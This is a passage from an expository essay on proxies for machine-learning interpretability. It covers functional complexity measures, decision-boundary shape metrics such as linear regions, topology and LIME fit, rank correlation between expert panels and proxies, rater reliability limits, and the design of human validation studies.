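| Model | Error | Main effect complexity | Interaction strength | Features used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 6.0 | 2.8 | 0.09 | 3 |
| Decision tree of depth two | 6.7 | 3.0 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Linear model with a penalty on its weights | 5.1 | 1.0 | 0.00 | 6 |
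| Boosted additive model | 5.3 | 1.1 | 0.00 | 4 |
| Support vector machine | 4.6 | 1.0 | 0.12 | 8 |
| Linear model | 4.9 | 1.0 | 0.00 | 8 |
| Random forest | 4.6 | 1.7 | 0.30 | 8 |

The small tree's interaction strength of 0.02 must be an estimation error, because a model with one feature has nothing to interact with.

### Two models, one function

The small tree has the worst main effect complexity in the table, 3.0, while the random forest has 1.7. Yet the tree applies at most three tests to a single measurement and has at most four possible predictions. Anyone could learn to use it in a minute, whereas nobody could work out the forest's predictions by hand. The tree scores badly because its effect is a step function, and the measure increases with every step. The forest averages many step functions into something closer to a straight line.

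Molnar and colleagues acknowledge that their measures don't account for a model's structure and can be high for short trees. This is true of all functional measures, so two models that give the same output for every input always get the same score. Someone could build a neural network with thousands of weights that reproduces the small tree exactly. It would also use one feature and score 3.0 on main effect complexity, but only the tree is simulatable. A ranking meant to reflect simulatability therefore needs information about the models' form, such as a count of nodes or coefficients.

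*A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (Allerbo and Schön, 2026) makes a related distinction between the complexity of a model and that of the function it computes. A complex model can always compute a simple function, for instance if all its parameters are zero. The paper's measure is of the model's complexity, and roughly describes how freely the model's predictions for different inputs can vary. It applies to many families of models, and it rises with each split in a tree. For the k-nearest-neighbours method it equals 1 − (k − 1)/(n − 1), where n is the number of training examples.

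This may be a good measure of flexibility, but a flexible model isn't necessarily hard to understand. With k = 1, the method copies the outcome of the most similar past case, and its complexity is 1, the maximum. A loan officer could easily follow the reasoning "the most similar past applicant defaulted". Using 11 neighbours out of 101 past cases lowers the complexity to 0.9, although the officer then has ten more cases to look at.

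The best reply to the same-function argument is that it doesn't matter for explanations added after training. Molnar and colleagues designed their measures for people who will see plots of a model's effects and never look inside it. Those people will find the tree and the network that copies it equally easy to understand, because the plots are identical. The plots describe the model completely if interaction strength is zero, but they can mislead if it is high. In bicycle rental data that Herbinger and colleagues examined, the time of day had a different effect on working days than on other days, so a single average curve represented neither well.

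This reply seems right for interaction strength and the number of features, but it is less convincing for main effect complexity, because a plot with four steps is not obviously harder to read than a gentle curve. In *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (2024), Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues asked 57 people to rate the mental effort of reading such plots. The number of kinks, points where a curve turns from rising to falling or the reverse, explained 86.4% of the variation in average ratings across 144 plots. A staircase that only goes up has no kinks, so by this measure it would be as easy to read as a straight line. The plots had no labels and people rated only perceived effort, so the study doesn't show whether they understood the plots correctly.

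### Weights or Pareto order

Ranking the models requires combining the three measures into one score. The obvious way is a weighted sum, like the one Islam and colleagues use for interaction strength and cognitive chunks. The table below divides each abalone measure by its highest value among the seven models, then averages the three with different weights. Lower scores are better.

| Model | Equal weights | Half on main effect complexity | Half on features used |
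|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted additive model | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Linear model with a penalty | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Decision tree of depth two | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Linear model | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Decision tree | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Support vector machine | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Random forest | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.89 |

The small tree ranks third with equal weights, fifth if main effect complexity gets half the weight, and first if the number of features gets half. The forest would rank ahead of the tree only if main effect complexity got at least about 68% of the weight, with the rest split evenly. The tree's lead over the forest is therefore fairly robust, but its exact rank depends mostly on which measures one prefers to emphasize.

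Pareto order ranks models without weighting the measures. One model ranks above another only if it is no worse on every measure and better on at least one. The penalised linear model ranks above the ordinary one because they tie on two measures and it uses six features instead of eight. It also ranks above the support vector machine and the forest. No model ranks above either tree, the boosted additive model or the penalised linear model. Neither the small tree nor the forest ranks above the other, since the tree is better on two measures and the forest on one.

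A ranking that doesn't place a three-question tree above a random forest is not very helpful. One questionable measure can prevent a comparison that everyone would otherwise agree on. No model ranks above the larger tree either, and this is only because its main effect complexity is 2.8 instead of 3.0. Without that measure, the small tree would rank above it.

Adding measures makes the order even less decisive. If prediction error counts too, six of the seven models have no other model ranked above them. The forest is the exception, because the support vector machine matches its error, at least to the one decimal place in the table, and has simpler effects and weaker interactions. Molnar and colleagues suggest preferring the support vector machine for this reason, though it would be no easier to work through by hand. They also searched over many model types and settings to predict the quality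 of white wines, and found 27 models that no other model ranked above. These used between one and eleven features and had interaction strengths from 0 to 0.71.

A shortlist may be enough for choosing a model. Karl, Pielok and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, argue that people often can't say how they would trade one goal against another before they see the options. A Pareto set lets experts look at the candidates before they decide. *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (2025) applies this to explanations, letting the user choose among several that trade accuracy against ease of understanding. But a researcher who wants to correlate interpretability with accuracy, or compare a proxy with a panel's ranking, needs a position for every model, which Pareto order does not provide.

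### Counting interactions and reversals

In *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models*, Schneider, Bischl and Thomas revised the three measures. Theirs are the proportion of features the model uses, the proportion of feature pairs that interact, and the proportion of features with a non-monotone effect. An effect is monotone if it never changes direction, as when a credit score never falls as income rises. An effect that rises in steps is monotone however many steps it has, so the third measure does not share main effect complexity's bias against short trees.

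However, counting pairs gives a weak interaction the same weight as a strong one. In the model with a job and savings, the only possible pair interacts, so the proportion is 1, the worst possible score, although interaction strength is only 0.04. The count also includes indirect links, so if income interacts with debt and debt with age, income and age count as interacting too. In a model with ten features, this chain would make up three of the 45 pairs, a proportion of 0.07.

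In practice, the measure of monotone effects depends on how a model was trained, not only on the function it computes. Testing whether a complicated model's effects are monotone is difficult and error-prone, so a feature counts as monotone only if the training method guarantees it. Two boosted models could therefore compute the same monotone function and get different scores because only one was trained with the guarantee. Requiring a guarantee is reasonable for a bank that must promise applicants that a higher income will never hurt them, but it does not make the function any easier to understand.

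The researchers also built a search method that looks for accurate models with low values on all three measures, and tested it on twenty classification datasets. On average, in 81% of runs it found a model that ranked above the random forest in Pareto order, counting accuracy as well as the three measures. The figure was 46% for explainable boosting machines, a type of additive model that allows some interactions, and 30% for penalised linear models. The forest was unlikely to do well on the three measures because it typically uses many features and interactions, and every feature it uses counts as non-monotone, since its training doesn't guarantee that a feature's effect runs in one direction.

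## Measuring the shape of the decision boundary

Atrey and colleagues also considered using the shape of the decision boundary, where a classifier's answer changes, in place of expert judgment. With two features, the boundary is a line or curve that can be drawn, and a smooth curve looks easier to understand than a jagged one. Turning that impression into a number is harder, especially since most models have far more than two features, so their boundaries can't be seen.

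### Lines and strips on a square

Suppose a bank scales two features, x₁ and x₂, from 0 to 1, so that every applicant is a point in a unit square. A classifier approves applicants in one part of the square and rejects the rest, and the decision boundary separates the two parts. One natural score is the length of the boundary's description. To measure it, we choose a set of basic shapes and an error tolerance, then count the shapes needed to draw the boundary.

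Take the diagonal x₁ + x₂ = 1. Logistic regression describes it exactly with one line. A decision tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold, so its boundary consists of horizontal and vertical segments. It can approximate the diagonal by cutting the square into k vertical strips of equal width, then splitting each strip at the height where the diagonal crosses its middle. Within each strip, the tree is wrong about two small triangles. Each has two sides of length 1/(2k) and an area of 1/(8k²), so the total is

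error = k × 2 × 1/(8k²) = 1/(4k)

With 25 strips, the tree has 50 leaves and disagrees with the diagonal on 1% of the square. Reducing this to 0.1% takes 500 leaves, and no finite tree matches the diagonal exactly. With a third feature and the plane x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 1.5 in a cube, the same approach takes roughly a thousand leaves to reduce the disagreement to 1%, while logistic regression needs only one more weight.

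Now suppose the bank approves applicants only if both features are above 0.5. A tree can represent this rule exactly with two questions and three leaves. No single line can, and even the best one misclassifies about 8% of the square. How simple a boundary is therefore depends on the shapes used to describe it. The diagonal is simpler than this corner when described with lines, but more complex when described with tree questions.

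The right vocabulary depends partly on what people already have words for. If x₁ is credit card debt and x₂ is a car loan, a loan officer would think of the diagonal as a limit on total debt, which is a simple idea. If the bank added total debt as a feature, a tree could represent the diagonal with one split.

*Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2019) fits a decision tree to a neural network's predictions and measures the average number of tests needed to reach a prediction. If applicants are evenly spread over the square, the corner scores 1.5, because half of them need one test and half need two. The 25-strip tree for the diagonal scores about 5.7 if its tests are arranged efficiently. By this measure the diagonal is about four times as complex as the corner, but by number of leaves it is about seventeen times as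 complex. Wu and colleagues prefer the average number of tests because it reflects the work of simulating a typical prediction.

Using the score as a penalty during training encourages the network to learn a boundary that a small tree can imitate. On a test problem whose true boundary was a parabola, strong versions of two standard penalties produced straight lines with poor accuracy. The tree penalty produced boundaries made of horizontal and vertical segments, which predicted better at short path lengths. On medical and speech data, the trees agreed with their networks on 81% to 93% of test examples, so the path length describes the network only approximately.

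### Counting flat pieces

Many neural networks use units called ReLUs, which compute a weighted sum and replace it with zero if it is negative. Such a network divides the input space into regions and applies one linear formula in each. Counting these linear regions is a popular way to measure how complicated the network's function is.

A network can have an enormous number of linear regions. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, describe a network that draws a sawtooth with 2ⁿ teeth using only 3n + 4 units, so 64 units are enough for over a million teeth. But small random changes to the weights destroy most of this pattern, and ordinary networks don't produce anything similar. Hanin and Rolnick prove that along a straight line through the input space, a randomly initialised network has an average number of regions proportional to its number of units.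 They also trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and found about one region per unit at the start, with only modest changes during training. In a flat plane through the inputs of a network with 192 units, they found on the order of 192², or about 40,000, regions.

Researchers developed the region count to study expressivity, meaning which functions a network can represent. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), a survey, reports that the expected number of regions grows similarly in deep and shallow networks. If the number of regions mostly reflects the number of units, then as a proxy for interpretability it may add little to counting the units, which is much easier.

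Counting linear regions is practical along a line or in a plane, because a computer can work through the network one layer at a time, but not across the whole input space. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that the full count is NP-hard and #P-hard even for networks with one hidden layer. With two or more hidden layers, even approximating the count is hard. They also find that researchers use several non-equivalent definitions of a linear region, so published counts may not be comparable.

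A more basic problem is that most linear regions may be far from the decision boundary. Piwek, Klukowski and Hu (2023), in *Exact Count of Boundary Pieces of ReLU Classifiers*, therefore count the flat pieces of the boundary itself. They trained small networks to separate two interlocking spirals, using either ordinary training or one of two methods meant to make networks more robust. One method adds random noise to the training examples. The other is adversarial training, which alters the examples slightly to fool the network. The table shows averages over ten networks.

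| Training | Boundary pieces | Linear regions | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 2,432 | 50.20% |
| Ordinary | 377 | 1,915 | 93.60% |
| With random noise | 272 | 1,493 | 99.15% |
| Adversarial | 259 | 1,241 | 99.35% |

Ordinary training quadrupled the number of boundary pieces while reducing the number of regions, so whether a model became more complex can depend on which count is used. Piwek and colleagues want to use boundary counts to train classifiers that are more robust and do better on new data. Their exact method is impractical for large networks, and they tested it only with two features.

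They also acknowledge that the count ignores how long the pieces are and how they fit together. On an easier dataset, three networks had visibly different boundaries but similar counts of 46, 41 and 40. A person would probably describe the boundary in the harder problem as "a spiral", whether it has 259 pieces or 377.

### The spread of boundary points

With many features, sampling points from the decision boundary is easier than describing all of it. Guan and Loew (2020), in *Analysis of Generalizability of Deep Neural Networks*, pick one training example from each class and move along the straight line between them until the model's output is close to 0.5. A binary search, which halves the remaining distance at each step, needs only about eight checks to locate the boundary as precisely as checking 256 positions along the line.

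They repeat this for many pairs and use principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the points vary most and the variance along each. The score is

score = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln n

Here n is the number of features and pᵢ is the share of the total variance along direction i. The sum is the same entropy as in the effective number of features. The score is 0 if all the points lie on one straight line and 1 if they vary equally in every direction.

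The diagonal scores 0. If the sampled points lie evenly along the boundary, the corner's variance shares are 0.8 and 0.2, which give a score of 0.72. The 25-strip staircase scores 0.005 because its steps are tiny compared with its length. The score therefore ranks a 50-leaf tree just behind a straight line and well ahead of a three-leaf tree.

The score also depends on the units, as a count of coefficients does. If the bank measures x₁ in units a tenth the size, its values become ten times larger and the corner's score falls from 0.72 to about 0.06, though the rule is the same.

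Guan and Loew point out that a circle gets the maximum score of 1, although few people would call it the most complex boundary possible. They mostly use a local version of the score instead. They take one example and several neighbouring examples from the other class, score the boundary points between them, and repeat this across the dataset. They note that a low local score does not guarantee a simple boundary, because the sampled points can happen to line up even when the boundary is jagged.

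They aimed to predict generalization, or how well a model performs on new data, without setting aside test data. On a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, a network with 97.0% test accuracy had an average local score of 0.087, and one with 92.1% had 0.113. Like Obster and colleagues, they used accuracy to validate their scale. They also warn that the score is meaningless for a single model and cannot be compared across datasets.

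*Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary* (Lei, He and colleagues, 2022) measures how much the boundary varies with the training procedure and the data. Networks with less variable boundaries generalized better. This measure resembles Margot and Luta's stability term and has the same limitation.

### Parts and holes

Topology concerns properties of a shape that survive stretching and bending, such as its number of separate parts and holes. In *Topological Data Analysis of Decision Boundaries with Application to Model Selection*, Ramamurthy, Varshney and Mody (2018) estimate these numbers for a decision boundary. Their program links nearby examples from opposite classes, then links examples of the same class that share a neighbour across the boundary. It gradually increases the distance that counts as nearby and records which parts and holes persist. This takes less than a minute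 for about 1,000 examples per class.

The measure is designed for choosing among models that someone else has already trained. For instance, the data for telling handwritten 0s from 4s had a complexity of 479. A model trained on 0s and 9s had a similar complexity, 525, and classified 96.08% of the 0s and 4s correctly. A model trained on 0s and 5s had a complexity of 1,058 and classified 63.41% correctly. Part of that difference may be because a 4 looks more like a 9 than like a 5. Still, across 45 pairs of classes from each of three image collections, models with complexity similar to that of the data did better on average than those with very different complexity.

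Topology leaves out too much for someone trying to understand a model. For example, a straight line and a tightly wound spiral both have one part and no holes. The table shows the measures introduced so far for the boundaries on the square.

| Boundary | Straight pieces | Tree leaves | Spread of points | Parts | Holes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | 1 | 50 (for 1% error) | 0.000 | 1 | 0 |
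| Both features above 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 0.722 | 1 | 0 |
| Staircase with 25 strips | 49 | 50 | 0.005 | 1 | 0 |

The corner-shaped boundary ranks first of the three by number of tree leaves, second by number of straight pieces and last by spread. Topology does not distinguish the three shapes. Since the measures disagree even about shapes simple enough to draw by hand, there is little reason to trust any one of them on data with 30 features.

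### Fitting a line near one input

A boundary can be complicated overall but nearly straight around any one applicant. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, relies on this. It creates thousands of variations on an input, runs the model on each, and fits a linear model that gives more weight to the closer variations. The linear model minimises

error = Σ exp(−D²/σ²) × (model's output − linear model's output)²

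D is a variation's distance from the original input, and σ sets how quickly the weights fall with distance. Ribeiro and colleagues also limit the number of features in the linear model so people can read it. On a laptop, explaining one prediction took under three seconds for a random forest with 1,000 trees and around ten minutes for a large image network.

LIME is designed to explain predictions, but the error of its linear explanations can also be used to score the model. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a model that is highly non-linear even near the input may have no faithful linear explanation, and they suggest using the error to detect this. Averaging the error over many inputs gives a proxy that works for any model and, unlike the boundary measures, for regression as well.

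However, this measure penalises trees for the wrong reason. Suppose a tree asks one question and outputs 0 below an income threshold and 1 above it. If the variations of the input are spread evenly on both sides of the threshold and weighted equally, the best straight line leaves 25% of the variance in the output unexplained. Choosing a smaller neighbourhood does not help, because the jump is just as abrupt at any scale, whereas a smooth neural network becomes closer to linear as the neighbourhood shrinks. *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (Plumb et al., 2019) also reports that small decision trees are difficult for LIME to explain. A linear regression, meanwhile, fits perfectly even if it has a thousand features.

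The score is most useful for models that people see only through local explanations. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to consider complexity in such cases. The paper defines an explanation as informative if it narrows down how the model might behave on other inputs, beyond what the prediction already reveals. Shapley values are informative for trees of small enough depth, but not for trees of unlimited depth, where trees that behave very differently can share the same prediction and Shapley values. Similarly, a model's slope at one input is informative only if the model's steepness and curvature are limited. These proofs concern what someone could deduce in principle, so they don't show what people actually understand.

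### The evidence from people

No study through 2026 appears to have tested whether people understand a classifier better when its boundary has fewer pieces, less spread or simpler topology. Most of these measures come from research on generalization or model selection, which did not require such a test. More recent papers sometimes assume that simpler boundaries make a model more interpretable. *Learning Ensembles of Interpretable Simple Structure* (2025) compares a tree trained on a whole dataset with trees trained on separate parts of it, and presents the simpler boundaries of the separate trees as evidence of interpretability. But someone using the separate trees would also have to know which tree applies to each case.

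The closest human evidence concerns local linear fit. Plumb and colleagues trained two networks to predict house prices, one normally and one with a penalty for being hard to approximate with a line near each training example. Participants saw local explanations of each network and had to raise a predicted price into a target range by changing one feature at a time. After the researchers excluded six people who seemed to be clicking randomly, the remaining 54 needed an average of 8.00 steps with the penalised network and 11.45 with the normal one. When asked which network's explanations were more useful, 28 chose the penalised network, 11 chose the normal one and 15 had no preference.

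This is decent evidence that a better local fit makes explanations more useful, but weaker evidence that it improves understanding. The researchers hid the feature names, so participants could not use their knowledge of houses. The task was also easier with the penalised network for a simple program that followed the explanations, which suggests that much of the benefit came from more accurate instructions. The task was regression, so there was no decision boundary, and the study did not compare model families.

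For path length, Wu and colleagues consulted one clinician, who said the trees helped him understand what the networks might be doing. He thought the features used to predict the need for a ventilator were sensible because they all measure breathing. Another tree predicted a lower risk of death for some young patients with organ failure than for some without it, which he found counterintuitive. Noticing this is a benefit, but one expert's comments can't establish that shorter paths are easier to understand.

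### What a boundary leaves out

Even a perfect measure of the boundary would not capture the model's confidence. Suppose two logistic regressions both have the diagonal as their boundary, and so get the same boundary score, but one has weights of 1 and the other has weights of 10. For an applicant with 0.9 on both features, the first gives a 69% probability of repayment and the second gives 99.97%. If the bank requires a probability of at least 80%, the first model approves nobody, and the second approves anyone whose features add up to about 1.14 or more. A loan officer who knew only the boundary could not have predicted these probabilities or approvals.

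Regression models have no classes, so they have no decision boundary. A cut-off, such as a predicted house price of €200,000, would create one, but each cut-off would have its own boundary, and some might be much simpler than others.

The shape of a decision boundary also doesn't show whether the features that define it mean anything to people. The last layer of an ordinary neural network classifier computes weighted sums of the units in the layer before it, so the boundary between two classes is flat in terms of those units, however large the network is. That simplicity doesn't help a loan officer who doesn't know what the units represent.

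## Comparing two rankings statistically

A rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, such as a panel's and a proxy's. It is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The result can easily mislead, especially when it covers only five or six models.

### Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients

The two usual rank correlations are Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ:

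ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. C is the number of pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. The denominator of the second formula is the total number of pairs.

*A new measure of rank correlation* (Kendall, 1938) recommended τ as easy to calculate and natural to interpret. If τ is 0.4, for example, the rankings agree on 70% of pairs and disagree on 30%. Spearman's ρ squares the differences in rank, so one model that is two places out counts as much as four models that are one place out. Tied models share the average of their ranks, and both formulas then need a correction.

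Both coefficients ignore the size of the gaps between models, which is useful for quantities like parameter counts. Across the six models that Atrey and colleagues scored, the ordinary correlation between the experts' average ratings and the number of parameters is 0.63. Adding one to each count, because VADER's is zero, and then taking the logarithm raises the correlation to 0.96. Rank correlations don't change, because the models stay in the same order.

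### Experts and parameter counts

The panel ranked those six models in the same order as their parameter counts. Every rank difference d is therefore 0, all 15 pairs agree, and both correlations are 1. Six models have 720 possible orders, so a random order would match the panel's with probability 1/720.

The panel's scores therefore put the models in the same order as the counts and differed only in the spacing between models. Even the spacing was fairly predictable, since the scores had a correlation of 0.96 with the logarithm of the counts.

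This is evidence that parameter count can reproduce a panel's ranking, but it has limits. The experts presumably knew that BERT is far larger than logistic regression, so they may have used size as a guide themselves. The counts also seem to describe toy models. With 100,000 inputs instead of two, logistic regression and naive Bayes would tie, which would lower ρ to 0.99 even if the other four models kept their ranks.

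The test was also very easy. On these six models, no new proxy could do better than parameter count, which is already in the formula that Atrey and colleagues use. Showing that a new proxy improves on it would require models that experts rank differently from their order by size.

### The literature and the medical students

The study by Herm and colleagues is a less clear-cut case. The table compares how five model families rank in earlier literature with how they rank by the medical students' median ratings on the heart data.

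| Model | Rank in literature | Rank by students | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 1 | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| Decision tree | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Support vector machine | 3 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| Random forest | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Deep neural network | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 10, so ρ = 1 − 60/120 = 0.5. Seven of the ten pairs agree and three disagree, so τ = (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4.

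Kendall's paper tests whether such a value could be luck by comparing one ranking with every possible ranking. Five models can be ordered in 120 ways, and 29 of these orders reverse at most three pairs, according to OEIS, an online encyclopedia of integer sequences. A random order would therefore match the literature at least as well as the students did 24% of the time. For Spearman's ρ, the figure is 27 orders, or 22.5%. The data are compatible with the students sharing much of the literature's view or none of it.

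The two rankings correlate only because the deep network is last in both. Without it, the rankings agree on three of the remaining six pairs and disagree on three, and both correlations are exactly 0. The network was also the only model that came with no explanation, so its last place is weak evidence about whether students and researchers judge explanations alike.

The result is also fragile because the ratings did not clearly separate the tree from the forest, or linear regression from the support vector machine. If a slightly different group of students had reversed both pairs, ρ would have been 0.1 and τ would have been 0.

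On the brain scans, where the students' medians tied both pairs, ρ is 0.32 and τ is 0.22 after correcting for ties. The two groups of students agreed with each other much more than either did with the literature. The correlation between their rankings is 0.95, and only 4 of the 120 possible orders would fit the brain-scan ranking as well as the heart ranking does. So the students probably shared a view of these displays that differed from the textbook one.

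### Why five or six models settle little

With so few models, only near-perfect agreement can be distinguished from chance. OnlineStatBook's *Rank Randomization for Association (Spearman's ρ)* works through an example with five items and a correlation of 0.90. Of the 120 possible orders, five (4.2%) give a correlation at least that high. If the test also counts strong negative correlations, the figure doubles to about 8%, which is above the usual 5% threshold. Agreement between two rankings of five models is then significant only if the rankings match exactly.

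The threshold falls as the number of models rises. In a University of Washington table of critical values, it is 0.886 for six items, 0.648 for ten and 0.450 for twenty.

A statistically significant correlation only makes it unlikely that the rankings are unrelated. A proxy with a correlation of 0.45 on twenty models would just reach significance, yet it would typically put about a third of the pairs in the wrong order, which is too many for it to replace an expert panel.

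A confidence interval is more informative than a pass or fail on a significance test. For the students' ρ of 0.5 on five models, the standard approximation gives a 95% interval from about −0.7 to 0.96, which covers most of the possible range. The approximation is poor for samples this small, but a better method would still give a wide interval. The ten-item worked example in StatsDirect's *Kendall's Rank Correlation* also has a wide interval, from 0.14 to 0.89 for a τ of 0.51. With thirty models, a ρ of 0.5 would have an interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.7.

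*A robust Spearman correlation coefficient permutation test* (2024) reports that the Spearman correlation test in most statistical packages is theoretically incorrect and performs poorly in small samples. For five or six models, it is safer to have a computer list every possible order of one ranking and count how many agree with the other ranking at least as closely as the observed order does.

### The limit set by unreliable raters

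Even with hundreds of models, a perfect proxy would not reach a correlation of 1 with a panel whose ratings are noisy. The ratings' reliability, the share of their variation that reflects real differences, limits the correlation we can expect:

highest expected correlation = √(panel's reliability × proxy's reliability)

Measurement noise limits the expected correlation between the panel's ranking and the proxy's to the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If the panel's reliability is 0.6 and the proxy is an exact count, with a reliability of 1, the limit is √0.6, or about 0.77. Some proxies are noisy too, such as permutation importance, which varies with the random shuffles. If the proxy's reliability were 0.8, the limit would fall to 0.69. The formula strictly applies to ordinary correlations, but rank correlations behave similarly, and the correlation in a small sample can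 exceed the limit by chance.

Averaging more raters raises the limit. If one rater has reliability r, the average of m similar raters has reliability mr / (1 + (m − 1)r). The analysis of variance that Herm and colleagues published for the heart data implies a reliability of about 0.37 for a single student, which gives these limits:

| Students averaged | Reliability | Highest expected correlation |
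|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Noisy ratings are therefore not the main reason for the students' low correlation with the literature, since a hundred students were plenty. The comparison included too few models, only five, and recruiting another thousand students would not have helped with that.

Other panels are much less reliable. The nine people who rated an interpretability system's output had a reliability of 0.30, which limits a proxy's correlation with their ratings to 0.55. A proxy that correlated at 0.5 would be close to that limit.

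Researchers sometimes correct for this by dividing the observed correlation by the limit. With a panel reliability of 0.6, an observed correlation of 0.5 becomes 0.65, an estimate of how well the proxy would match a noise-free panel. I would treat such figures cautiously because the reliability is itself an estimate and the corrected correlation can exceed 1.

Highly reliable ratings can also be wrong, because averaging doesn't remove an error that all the raters share, such as overrating a forest's interpretability after seeing only part of it.

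### Agreement across families and within them

A proxy can match a panel well overall and still be useless for choosing between two models of the same type. In an invented example with nine credit models, the smaller models of each type use a credit bureau's coded summary variables, and the larger ones use more features, but familiar ones such as income and debt. The panel prefers familiar features, while the proxy is size, counted in weights or nodes.

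| Invented model | Size | Rank by size | Panel's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model A | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Linear model B | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| Linear model C | 14 | 3 | 1 |
| Tree A | 31 | 4 | 6 |
| Tree B | 45 | 5 | 5 |
| Tree C | 63 | 6 | 4 |
| Neural network A | 500 | 7 | 9 |
| Neural network B | 2,000 | 8 | 8 |
| Neural network C | 9,000 | 9 | 7 |

Spearman's ρ between the proxy's ranking and the panel's is 0.80, above the 5% significance threshold of 0.700 for nine models. Within every family, however, the proxy reverses the panel's order, giving a correlation of −1. A bank that used the proxy to pick the most interpretable linear model would get the one the panel ranked least interpretable.

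The proxy does well overall because it separates the model families. Scoring every linear model 1, every tree 2 and every network 3, regardless of size, gives a ρ of 0.95 with the panel, even though these scores don't distinguish between models in the same family. A proxy has to beat this result to add anything to the family labels.

Larger studies have the same problem. Suppose a study has six models from each of five families, and a proxy orders the families perfectly but orders the models within each family at random. Only 75 of the 435 pairs of models are from the same family, so τ would average 0.83, and ρ would average 0.96.

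Atrey and colleagues' six models all come from different families, so their perfect correlation doesn't show whether parameter count can rank models within a family. Obster and colleagues' scale sorts by family before size, so it would probably correlate well with any panel that believed in the same order of families, and most of that agreement would come from the shared order.

Comparisons within a family are also harder for the raters. Suppose the noise in a panel's average ratings has a variance of 0.1. If the real differences among models from many families have a variance of 1, reliability is 0.91 and the limit on the correlation is 0.95. Among linear models alone, the real differences might have a variance of only 0.1, which would lower reliability to 0.5 and the limit to 0.71. A moderate correlation within a family may therefore be a better result than it looks.

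Conversely, a count of weights or nodes may rank models well within a family but not between families, which is fine for someone who has already decided to use a tree.

### Designing a sound check

A study that could show whether a proxy deserves to replace a panel would go roughly like this:

1. Fix the audience and the task before choosing any models. "Loan officers predicting whether the model will approve an applicant" is specific enough to test, whereas "interpretability" is not.
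2. Fit several models in each family, at different sizes. The sizes should overlap between families, with some large linear models and some tiny networks, or nobody will be able to separate the effect of size from the effect of family. Herm and colleagues had one random forest stand for all ensembles, and they recommend testing several kinds.
3. Collect both ratings and task results. Show people the whole model, in random order, without its accuracy. Herm and colleagues also avoided the colours and chart styles of common software packages, in case a familiar look swayed the ratings. They did not measure whether the explanations helped anyone do a task better.
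4. Compute the proxies without seeing the ratings or the task results. Most proxies leave room for choices, such as nodes or depth, raw counts or logarithms, and the weights in a sum. For the abalone models, changing the weights moved the small tree between first and fifth place, so a researcher who knew the panel's order could easily find weights that matched it.
5. Report correlations with intervals, both overall and within each family, next to the correlation for family labels alone and the limit set by reliability. Models from one family resemble each other, so thirty models from five families carry less information than thirty unrelated ones, and the intervals should allow for this.
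6. Leave one family out. Settle the proxy's formula using four families, then test it on the fifth, and repeat with each family in turn. A proxy that has only learned to recognise particular families should do badly here.

Thirty models would be a lot for one person to study carefully, but each participant could see a handful, as long as the models are assigned at random and enough people see each one. The task results take the most effort to collect, but without them, a disagreement between the proxy and the ratings is very hard to interpret.

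### What a disagreement can mean

When a proxy's ranking differs from a panel's, the proxy may be wrong. For example, main effect complexity scored a random forest as simpler than a three-question tree, which was probably a mistake.

The raters may also be wrong. The students probably rated a forest of 100 trees too highly, since it would rank far behind a single tree by node count. Herm and colleagues also mention a possible halo effect, where people who expect a model to perform well also rate its explanations higher.

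Both rankings may also be correct but measure different things. For instance, the proxy might reflect the work of tracing one prediction, while the panel is thinking of auditing the whole model.

Task results can often distinguish these cases. If people do better with the models that the panel ranked higher, the proxy is probably at fault, and vice versa. If the proxy predicts how well people trace single decisions and the panel's ranking predicts how well they spot a model's general flaws, the two measure different qualities, and which one to use depends on the task.

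## Testing proxies against what people can do

Researchers rarely collect task results. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainability and interpretability. Only 253 contained terms suggesting that people took part in the evaluation, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, reported a study with people. The search could have missed studies that described their participants in other words, but even five times as many would be only 3.5% of the total.

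### Running models by hand

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) tested a proxy on whole models from several families in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, one of the few studies to do so. They recruited 1,000 people online and gave each a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, in random order. They analysed the answers of the 930 people who passed a simple addition check and said they had fully tried to answer correctly.

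Each person did two tasks with each model. First, they ran the model by hand on one set of inputs and said whether its answer was yes or no. The tree came as a diagram. The logistic regression came as a worksheet with blanks, where people multiplied each input by its weight, added up the results and put the total through a final formula. For the network, they used the same worksheet for every unit, with one page per layer. For the second task, the researchers changed one of the inputs slightly and asked for the model's new answer. People could see their earlier working but had no blanks for redoing it.

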